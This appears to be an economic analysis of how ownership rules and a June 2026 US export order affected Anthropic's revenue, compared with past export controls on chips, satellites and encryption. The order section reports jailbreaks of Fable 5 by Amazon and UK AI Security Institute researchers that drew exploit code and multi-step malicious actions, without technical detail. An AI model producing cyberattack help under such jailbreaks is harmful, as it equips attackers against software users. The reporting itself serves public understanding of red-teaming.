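Spending by Anthropic's other customers is a rough guide to how much the refused customers' spending might have grown. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent as of September 30, 2026. Companies usually calculate this by dividing what their customers from a year earlier spend now by what those customers spent then. On that definition, the customers Anthropic had when the ownership rule took effect were together spending about nine times as much a year later.

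The constant-share calculation requires almost the same growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, converted to a yearly rate, was 9.7 times its revenue for 2025. If the barred customers had instead increased their spending ninefold, as the average existing customer did, they would have spent about $1.4–2.0 billion in those nine months. The higher estimate therefore requires only typical growth in the barred customers' spending.

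Chinese-owned groups' spending might well have grown more slowly, because they had ready alternatives in Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, which some had already chosen. Many would also have been reluctant to build important systems on an American model that the US government might later cut off. If their spending had tripled instead of rising ninefold, the loss over the nine months would have been about $450–675 million, or between 1 and 2 percent of revenue.

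The average also doesn't show how much of the growth came from a few buyers. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each. A single barred company that had grown to that size could have accounted for all of the higher estimate. If none had grown that large, the loss would probably be well below that estimate. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are large enough to spend that much, but all three develop their own models, which gives them a reason to limit their spending with a competitor.

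A loss of several hundred million dollars in those nine months seems more likely than one that stayed at the 2025 level, and $2 billion is plausible. Even the highest of these gross figures is small compared with Anthropic's growth. The company added $5.4 billion of revenue between the second quarter and the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million over the same interval. Under the constant-share assumption, the rule would have cost about $740 million to $1.1 billion in the third quarter, somewhat more than the price reductions and discounts did.

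### When the seller is short of computing capacity

All of these figures could overstate the damage if Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, because selling the same computing capacity to others could bring in as much money.

Other customers can fully replace the lost sales only if they want more than the provider lets them use, perhaps because it caps how many requests they can send, and will pay about the same price. The freed machines must also be able to serve them, which is not guaranteed when some of the capacity belongs to Amazon and some to Google. And the shortage has to last, because once the provider has spare machines, each refused customer is a lost sale again.

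A provider can also respond to a shortage by renting more machines at a higher price, so it doesn't have to turn other customers away. Refusing one customer then brings no replacement sale, but it lets the provider rent fewer of the expensive machines. As an invented example, suppose a customer would pay $100, and serving it costs $40 on machines under a long contract or $80 on machines rented at short notice. Refusing the customer costs the provider $60 of profit if it has enough long-contract machines, but only $20 if it is renting at short notice, because it can give up $80 worth of rented machines. Revenue falls by $100 in both cases.

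Anthropic was in something like the second position by the summer of 2026. The $5 billion of short-term computing that reduced its margin in the third quarter was equal to about half of its total spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter. Nolan reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. Under these conditions, extra business from Chinese-owned customers would have added more to revenue than to profit.

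It is harder to establish how tight capacity was in September 2025. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. On that schedule, it would have arranged capacity for September 2025 between March and September 2024. Its revenue was $386 million in all of 2024 and more than three times that in the third quarter of 2025 alone. If Anthropic had planned for much slower growth, it could easily have run short of capacity.

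However, Anthropic had a lot of computing power relative to its sales in 2025. By Sacra's figures, it spent $4.381 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year and earned $2.545 billion. Much of the computing must have gone into research and training, so the company had some room to shift machines from research to paying customers. It may also have done the reverse when it stopped serving Chinese-owned firms, using the freed machines to develop its next model. That work would not replace the lost revenue at first, but it would still be worth something to the company.

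The price cuts of 2026 are also some evidence against the idea that Anthropic could sell everything it had, since a seller with customers waiting does not usually need to charge less. Nolan reads the cuts as a possible sign of pricing pressure from rivals, which would mean that at least some customers had alternatives. But newer models may also be cheaper to run, or the company may have cut prices to keep customers from moving to a competitor.

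Anthropic has not shown that it resold the capacity it withheld from Chinese-owned customers, or at what price. Given the shortage, it is reasonable to think the company lost less profit than revenue. But the shortage is not enough reason to treat the lost revenue as zero, especially for 2026, when Anthropic could evidently buy more capacity if it paid enough.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

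The calculations so far also assume that the barred customers left. Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents that customers it found violating its usage policies or commercial terms had supplied an estimated 5 to 7 percent of revenue, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains, Anthropic records revenue as it provides the service, so the estimate consists of sales made before it restricted or closed the accounts.

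This range is close to the higher estimate of what the ownership rule cost, but that is probably a coincidence. Anthropic did not identify the customers, and customers can break its policies in many ways unrelated to ownership. Nobody outside the company can say what share were Chinese-owned.

But if even a tenth of this revenue came from customers whom the ownership rule excludes, Anthropic would have collected $170–230 million from them in nine months, about as much as the executive expected the rule to cost. The actual loss up to September 2026 would then be smaller than the estimates above, and more of it would still be to come. In August and September 2026, Anthropic expanded its systems for detecting violations, and it expects revenue from such accounts to shrink. It warned investors that this could slow its growth, and that some users might get around its safeguards or return under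 new accounts.

CTB with Zhou Zhou points out another passage in the listing documents, in which Anthropic acknowledges that its compliance measures have not always worked and that outsiders have got around its controls. The date of the rule is therefore a poor guide to when the revenue stopped. Presumably some customers lost access in September 2025, while others kept paying until Anthropic discovered who owned them.

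### OpenAI and Google

The public accounts lack the detailed regional figures from OpenAI and Google that might show whether Anthropic's competitors picked up the business it refused. Google's parent company, Alphabet, divides its revenue into a few broad regions, but only for the whole group, which earns most of its money from advertising. If a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore moved from Claude to Google's Gemini, its spending could not be separated from the rest of the total for Asia and the Pacific.

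OpenAI was still a private company when Anthropic began its listing, so it did not have to publish its revenue by region. Even with that breakdown, the two companies' revenues would be hard to compare, because OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft.

Regional revenue would also be the wrong measure of an ownership rule's effect, because it is usually recorded by where the customer is. The Dublin software firm owned from Shanghai would count as European. Anthropic or a competitor would have to report revenue by the customer's ultimate owner. Anthropic must have made some calculation like this to produce its executive's estimate, but the public has only the one rounded figure.

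The loss also depends on what the American government does next. For now, Anthropic gives up revenue that its American rivals can still earn. If the government barred every American provider from serving Chinese-owned customers, Anthropic's own rule would cost it nothing extra, and its rivals would lose whatever Chinese-owned business they had taken from Anthropic.

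## What happened when Washington closed foreign access to two models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for all its customers, including Americans. The shutdown lasted 18 days and probably cost the company no more than a few hundred million dollars in immediate sales. Anthropic's growth then slowed sharply in the third quarter, but several other causes overlapped with the order, and the accounts cannot show how many customers held back because they feared another shutdown.

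### From launch to return

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only about 50 vetted organisations could use it, through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had made generally available. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22.

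The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models within hours. Its other models stayed on sale, and Greenberg Traurig told clients these included Opus 4.8.

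Anthropic and the government negotiated for the next two weeks. On June 26 officials allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. It was due back on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", so customers who bought it there may have waited longer.

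The government attached conditions to lifting the controls. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds commitments that will take up company resources. Anthropic will give officials earlier access to new models that matter for national security, so they can test them before release, and will set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research.

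### Two accounts of the cause

The government said that a trusted company had found a serious flaw and that Anthropic had refused to deal with it. That company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Wheatley (2026), in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon's researchers had obtained information from Fable 5 that could help in cyberattacks. David Sacks said the White House then asked Amodei to patch or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Sacks's accusation that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness",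 according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from anyone, because foreigners could get it from a Chinese model.

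Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an interest in the result. Amazon was also not the only one to find weaknesses. On launch day, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had built a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. In two more days, they extended it so that Fable 5 would sometimes carry out several steps of a malicious task. Davies reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden uses. This sounds more serious than the flaw Anthropic described, although the company maintained that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Wheatley could not establish whether the British work influenced the order.

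Sacks had said the problem was easy to resolve, and he was partly right. By the end of June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. But the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging and passes them to Opus 4.8, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

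Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the government was targeting the company.

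### Why a nationality test shut out Americans too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as requests came in. It could have refused companies incorporated abroad, which the order also treated as foreign, but American companies with foreign employees were harder to screen.

Anthropic might eventually have asked users of the Claude app for a passport. But much of its revenue comes from other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig warned that the restriction could apply there too, even if a foreign employee used the model only indirectly. If a hospital in Texas had built Fable 5 into its scheduling system, Anthropic would have seen requests from the hospital's account, but not whether each came from a nurse on a work visa, whom the order barred, or a permanent resident, whom it allowed. The hospital would have known its employees'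 status, but to enforce the order it would have had to link its personnel records to every program that used the model.

Serving even one barred user would also have breached export law, while refusing an American would only have lost Anthropic a sale. With hundreds of millions of users and no time to prepare, a complete shutdown was the safe choice.

This changes the earlier calculation of lost revenue, because a seller that cannot separate barred customers from permitted ones loses sales to both. Customers in the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If Fable 5's sales followed a similar pattern, most of the lost sales were to customers the order allowed Anthropic to serve.

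The partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26 suggests a less disruptive method, in which the government approves named organisations. This is practical for a product with about 50 customers but would be very slow for one on general sale.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review calls this choice odd because the order barred citizens of every foreign country and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It fits the order better, but the government would still have to show that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

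For foreigners inside the United States, the government would have to show that Anthropic "released" technology or source code to them. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies. The government could answer that a determined user can distil the model from enough replies, so giving access amounts to handing over the model. *Harvard Law Review*'s essay counters that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

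Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and considers its authority plausible, because a model's instructions for a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. But to justify a ban on all use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those instructions. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the argument that, if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners serious hacking abilities, the cautious course was to suspend access first and examine the technical evidence afterwards.

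Congress has shown some doubt about how far existing law extends. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would apply export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. There would have been little need for the bill if the law already clearly covered such use.

Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. It argued that access to a model is not a release, and that the models and their outputs are informational material, which American sanctions law protects. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, so the court may never rule on either point. Without a ruling, foreign customers have little basis for judging whether a court would uphold a second order.

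### What eighteen days can show

An economist would call the shutdown a natural experiment, because an outside event abruptly changed what customers could buy. The government's order was not a response to changes in demand for Claude, so a sudden change in sales would be easier to attribute to the order.

The closure is a weak test of sales limits in most other ways. Foreign and American customers lost access together, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The models had been on sale for only three days, hardly long enough for a customer to build anything important on them. Every customer could go back to the Claude model it had used the week before. Large companies rarely change suppliers in under three weeks, so a customer that decided in June to leave might not have reduced its spending until autumn.

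By a rough estimate, Anthropic's immediate loss was about $270 million, or a little over 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue. The company's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter and $184 million a day in the third. If it was around $150 million a day in late June, sales over the 18 days came to about $2.7 billion. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have earned a fifth of that, which is a lot for a model in its first month, and that customers ran the same work on Opus 4.8 at half the price. If all those customers had bought from a competitor instead, the loss would have been about $540 million.

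The true figure may well be lower. Subscribers were not due to pay extra for Fable 5 until after June 22, so for its first ten days the shutdown took away a model they were getting at no extra charge. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer Willison (2026) says this shortage was why the company originally planned to drop Fable 5 from subscriptions. Some of the machines that would have run Fable 5 could therefore serve other paying customers.

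*How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, also predicted little damage to sales. Before the order, FutureSearch had predicted that Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $93 billion in May 2027, and it kept that figure afterwards. One reason was that Claude Code, Anthropic's fast-growing programming tool, ran on older models that the order did not cover. This is an informed outsider's forecast, made during the shutdown, and does not measure how customers responded.

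The calculation leaves out the value of having the best model for a while. Fable 5 launched on June 9. By mid-July, in Willison's view, competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from Moonshot's new Kimi model, had become too strong for Anthropic to keep Fable 5 out of its subscriptions. Anthropic added it to its more expensive plans on July 20. The shutdown took up about half of the time Anthropic might have had to charge a premium for Fable 5 without much competition. A delay of the same length would have cost less in an industry where products stay ahead for years.

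### The slowdown after the models came back

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, Nolan reports. The June order does not easily explain the slowdown, because the entire shutdown fell in the second quarter and Fable 5 was on sale for the whole of the third. If Anthropic had earned another $270 million in June, growth would have been about 150 percent in the second quarter and 43 percent in the third. The immediate loss therefore made the measured slowdown slightly smaller.

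Most of the fall in the growth rate came from the larger starting figure. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Had it added $6.8 billion again, growth would still have dropped to 59 percent. The third quarter fell about $1.4 billion short of that admittedly arbitrary standard. The price cuts and discounts described earlier account for about $600 million of the shortfall, and other causes account for the remaining $800 million or so.

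Several other factors could explain the rest. In October, before the full results were out, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI and others. He attributed this to Fable 5's data retention terms, the unpopularity of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra model. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. He did not include the June order among these explanations.

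The retention terms are a plausible cause. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks. On the night of the order, it admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or a bank may be unable to accept such terms at any price. The policy predates the order and applied throughout the third quarter.

Competition and unpopular models are also plausible explanations, and they may have worsened the shutdown's effects. Customers who lost Fable 5 had to fall back on Opus 4.8, one of the models that Mowshowitz says people disliked, while rivals were improving theirs. A customer who started looking for alternatives because of the shutdown might have tried GPT-5.6 Sol during or soon after it and stayed for the model's quality.

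Seasonal demand is the least convincing explanation. Anthropic's revenue grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 (76 percent) than in the fourth (48 percent), and a summer slowdown would have produced the opposite pattern. One year is weak evidence, however, for a company growing so fast.

The order could still have reduced third-quarter sales in two ways. The new classifier made Fable 5 less convenient for programmers, and some customers may have decided not to depend on a product that the government could withdraw. To account for the whole remaining $800 million, these effects would have had to reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by nearly 5 percent, and retention terms, unpopular models and competitors would have had to have no effect. A reduction of 1 or 2 percent, about $170–340 million, would fit the figures, and so would no reduction at all. In their accounts of the results,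 Nolan and EconoTimes report that Anthropic said the price cuts and discounts held back revenue growth, and they do not mention the order.

Quarterly revenue by region would help somewhat. If foreign customers' spending slowed more than American customers' after June, fear of another order would be a likely reason, since competitors' new models and the retention terms affected customers everywhere. The comparison would be imperfect, because American customers also learned from the shutdown that they could lose access.

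### Reactions abroad

The order applied equally to allies and adversaries. By its terms, it would have barred even British civil servants at the UK institute that had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards. When officials began to relax it on June 26, they approved only American organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners and some domestic ones. Foreign organisations that wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems therefore had to wait longer than some American ones.

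Most of the public reaction came from people who advise or comment on companies, and it was largely prediction, like the comments from Jim Reid and Lo described earlier. In a guide for businesses published while the models were still off, Digital Applied (2026) wrote of a "sovereignty backlash in Europe", meaning demands for less dependence on foreign technology. It advised readers to treat government export action as a separate risk when choosing a supplier. None of these sources counted cancelled contracts, and customers had little reason to cancel quickly because the interruption lasted 18 days and an older model was still available.

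The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies find out which of their systems used the two models, prepare to reroute that work and check which foreign employees had access. It recommended similar checks for frontier models from any provider. A company that follows this advice will probably keep using Claude but prepare to switch quickly. Anthropic then keeps most of the revenue, but a competitor with a better model or a lower price can take the business more easily. The same advice makes every American provider a little less attractive, including those the order didn't cover.

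Rozenshtein thought the US government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The quick reversal limited the damage, but customers still learned that they could lose access on a Friday evening.

### The chance of another order

Investors heard about the risk before Anthropic's shares went on sale. Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) asked whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully reflected the government's willingness to switch off the company's main product overnight. Anthropic's prospectus describes the June restrictions and warns that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus adds that such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees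 and investors, even if the company eventually prevails.

A prospectus has to list almost anything that might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects another order. It also doesn't indicate the size of the loss. The prospectus's mention of possible "material revenue losses" refers to the February measures.

FutureSearch tried to estimate how the risk affected Anthropic's stock market prospects. Its central forecasts for the listing date and the company's value barely changed, but its low-end forecast for the value fell. Before the order, it gave Anthropic a one-in-ten chance of being worth less than $750 billion 90 days after listing. That threshold fell to $627 billion during the shutdown and recovered to about $720 billion after the government relented. FutureSearch roughly attributes the remaining $30 billion gap to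 the knowledge that the government can cut off foreign access. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about a month earlier than FutureSearch had expected before the order, so there is no sign that the episode delayed the sale.

In October a senior official made a repeat seem more likely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told *The Information* that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited June as proof that the government would act, saying Anthropic came under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, and handles the government's relations with the companies.

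Used this way, an export control penalizes the seller through lost revenue. Most arguments for sales limits treat that loss as a regrettable side effect of keeping technology from a rival. A government that wants to discipline a company has less reason to keep the loss small. It also has less reason to choose a test that separates dangerous customers from harmless ones, since a test the company cannot apply will hurt the company more.

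Foreign customers therefore have to assess a different risk. A German manufacturer can estimate its chances of access under an ownership test by looking at its own shareholders, but nothing about the manufacturer matters if access depends on Anthropic's relations with Washington. It could switch to another American provider with better relations, but those can change too, and Michael was speaking about AI companies in general.

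Anthropic does not object in principle to the government having such a power. Amodei had called for one in an essay published days before the letter arrived, provided it relied on independent assessments and included protection against political favouritism. A published standard of that kind would let customers judge how likely a model was to be withdrawn. The June letter gave them no basis for doing so. The conditions that ended the shutdown bind Anthropic but do not limit when the Commerce Department may send another letter.

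## What earlier export limits did to the firms that sell

The only export control on access to an AI model lasted 18 days, so evidence on the slower effects has to come from other industries. American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about 8 percent of their revenue on average and did not find new customers within three years. Nvidia, however, lost most of its AI chip sales in China while its total revenue more than doubled. Whether other buyers were already waiting for the product probably explains much of the difference.

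### Suppliers whose customers came under controls

The best causal evidence comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper. They took the Chinese companies and institutions named on the Entity List and two related government lists, and used a commercial database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. Most of these suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery.

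In the 20 days after the announcement that a customer was on a list, its suppliers' shares did 2.5 percent worse than predicted, with most of the fall in the first few days. The figure comes from an event study, which predicted each supplier's returns from its usual relationship to the wider market, estimated from trading 150 to 50 days before the announcement. There was no clear fall before the announcement, which makes it more likely that the announcement was the cause.

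The average supplier lost an estimated $857 million in market value. Multiplying that by the 156 suppliers in the sample gives the paper's headline loss of $130 billion. The total is rough because reactions varied widely. In a quarter of the 250 events, the supplier's shares beat the prediction by at least 2.4 percent. Share prices also reflect only investors' guesses about future profits, and may include fear of further controls.

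Crosignani and colleagues used a second comparison to estimate the effects on the business itself. For each round of listings, they followed the affected suppliers from three years before to three years after, and compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. The United States and China were raising tariffs on each other for part of the period, but those tariffs hit both groups, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the listings from that of the tariffs.

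Relative to the comparison firms, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by a little over 8 percent and their employment by nearly 7 percent. Cash flow fell by about a fifth of its usual level. Banks cut their term loans to these suppliers by almost half, charged higher interest and lent for shorter periods, but left credit lines roughly unchanged. Spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The paper does not estimate the effect on research spending, which would matter more for a technological lead.

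The suppliers also lost Chinese customers that the government had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with such customers than they otherwise would have, and formed about 40 percent fewer new ones. (The paper's text puts the drop in new relationships at 60 to 68 percent, but its regression coefficients imply 38 to 41 percent.) Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared breaking the law if an unlisted buyer resold their goods to a listed one, or expected the government to list more firms.

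New customers elsewhere did not make up for this. The suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13 percent, and the number at home did not increase significantly. Customers in Europe and the rest of Asia did not make up a larger share either. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* also concludes that affected firms are not finding new buyers, but it relies on an earlier version of the same study, so it is not independent evidence.

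Investors also reacted to the wider risk. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that managers of mutual funds holding the affected shares sold shares in exporters to China.

The 8 percent figure should be treated with caution. The database records that a relationship exists, often based on company filings and press reports, so it can miss small customers. The main estimates leave out 17 cases in which a later listing of the same customer moved the supplier's share price more than the first one did. Including them makes the results noisier, though similar in direction. The study's company accounts end in 2022, before the surge in AI spending.

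### Nvidia's AI chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* The next month, the US restricted sales of such chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that it could still sell there, the last of which was the H20.

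On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the licence requirement, and had another $2.5 billion of orders it could not ship. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supply commitments it no longer expected to use, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

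Those lost sales come to $10.5 billion over two quarters in which Nvidia took in $90.8 billion, so its revenue might have been about 12 percent higher without the order. Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20 chips to one customer outside China, which replaced only a small part of the lost sales. It had built the chip for a market that could buy nothing better, so customers elsewhere had little reason to want it.

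Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. His estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. Over the same period, Nvidia's total revenue rose from $130.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 to $215.9 billion in the next, according to Fortune (2026). It was $293.6 billion in the first three quarters of the current fiscal year.

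| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue | Restricted chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion sold, $2.5 billion unshipped, $4.5 billion charge |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | about $8 billion of expected sales lost |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | under $0.9 billion sold |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion sold |

Nvidia might still have grown faster if it could have sold freely in China. Customers there accounted for about 13 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025. If they had kept that share, Nvidia's revenue would have been up to $44 billion higher in the first three quarters of the current fiscal year. This is an upper limit because Nvidia still sold some chips in China and could not make enough to meet demand elsewhere.

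Nvidia seems to have hardly needed Chinese sales to keep growing. For the quarter ending in April 2026, it forecast revenue of about $78 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, and took in $81.6 billion. It made the same assumption for the next two quarters and beat both forecasts. In the second of those quarters, revenue was $7.8 billion above the forecast, and China accounted for only $2.4 billion of that excess.

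By 2026 American rules were also no longer the main obstacle to chip sales in China. In January Washington began to consider licences for the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, with a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000. But Beijing restricted imports, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000 by November. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong.

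Nvidia then stopped shipping the licensed chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on November 17, a day after Washington issued new chip export rules, and gave no reason (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

This sequence gives some support to Huang's warning that lost customers would not easily come back. Washington reopened part of the market, but Beijing kept most of it closed to reduce its dependence on American technology. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls are unlikely to be the only reason, but they made self-sufficiency much easier to argue for. A seller's lost sales may therefore not return when its government lifts a limit.

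### Commercial satellites after 1999

American satellite makers faced a limit that covered customers almost everywhere. In the 1990s, after some Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed, US officials accused two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, of giving Chinese engineers advice that could also improve missiles. Congress then moved commercial communications satellites onto the US Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods, effective March 1999. An American firm now needed the department's permission to sell a television satellite to a British operator, and often even to discuss the technical details.

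By the industry's count, the US share of world commercial satellite exports fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, estimated in *Competing for Space* (2012) that the United States lost $21 billion of satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or around $2 billion a year.

In a 2007 government survey of the space industry, companies said the export rules cost them roughly $590 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That is less than a third of the trade group's annual average, even though the companies had every reason to blame the rules. They may have missed some losses, since they would have no record of customers who never asked for a bid.

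The fall in market share is hard to attribute to the rule because much else changed. The comparison starts in 1995, four years before the rule, so some of the decline may predate it. The satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, and investors lost interest in similar projects, many of which American firms had been building. European manufacturers merged into larger and stronger competitors around the same time. Operators also order only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so three or four contracts can move a country's share by more than ten percentage points.

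There is better evidence that the rules diverted at least some orders. The French manufacturer Alcatel developed a satellite without controlled American parts and sold it as "ITAR-free", a reference to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern the munitions list. Customers could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket, which they could not do with an American satellite, and one did so in 2005. American component makers also lost business, because Alcatel avoided their controlled parts.

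In early 2013, Congress let the president move most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and the change took effect in late 2014. By then, the controls had burdened sales to allied countries for about 15 years because of a concern about China. They probably caused a meaningful part of the decline, but nobody has shown that they caused most of it.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

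Encryption software is the earlier case closest to AI models in form, since a seller can copy either at almost no cost and deliver it over the internet. For most of the 1990s, US companies could generally export only weak encryption. Netscape, for example, offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and sold foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version in eight days, using around 120 computers.

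The Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobby group of American computer companies, warned in early 1996 that the controls could cause losses of up to $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. Two years later the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the controls could cost the economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years.

The National Academies' 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, was more cautious, suggesting losses of at least a few hundred million dollars a year. It also warned that, in the longer term, controls could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition", as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*.

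Foreign competition did appear. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The German company Brokat built a business selling European banks software that gave their customers strong encryption, even though the export versions of American browsers had only weak encryption. But most people did not choose a browser or an operating system for its encryption, and American companies still dominated the world market for both when the government relaxed the export controls in January 2000. The controls mostly cost them sales of specialist security products.

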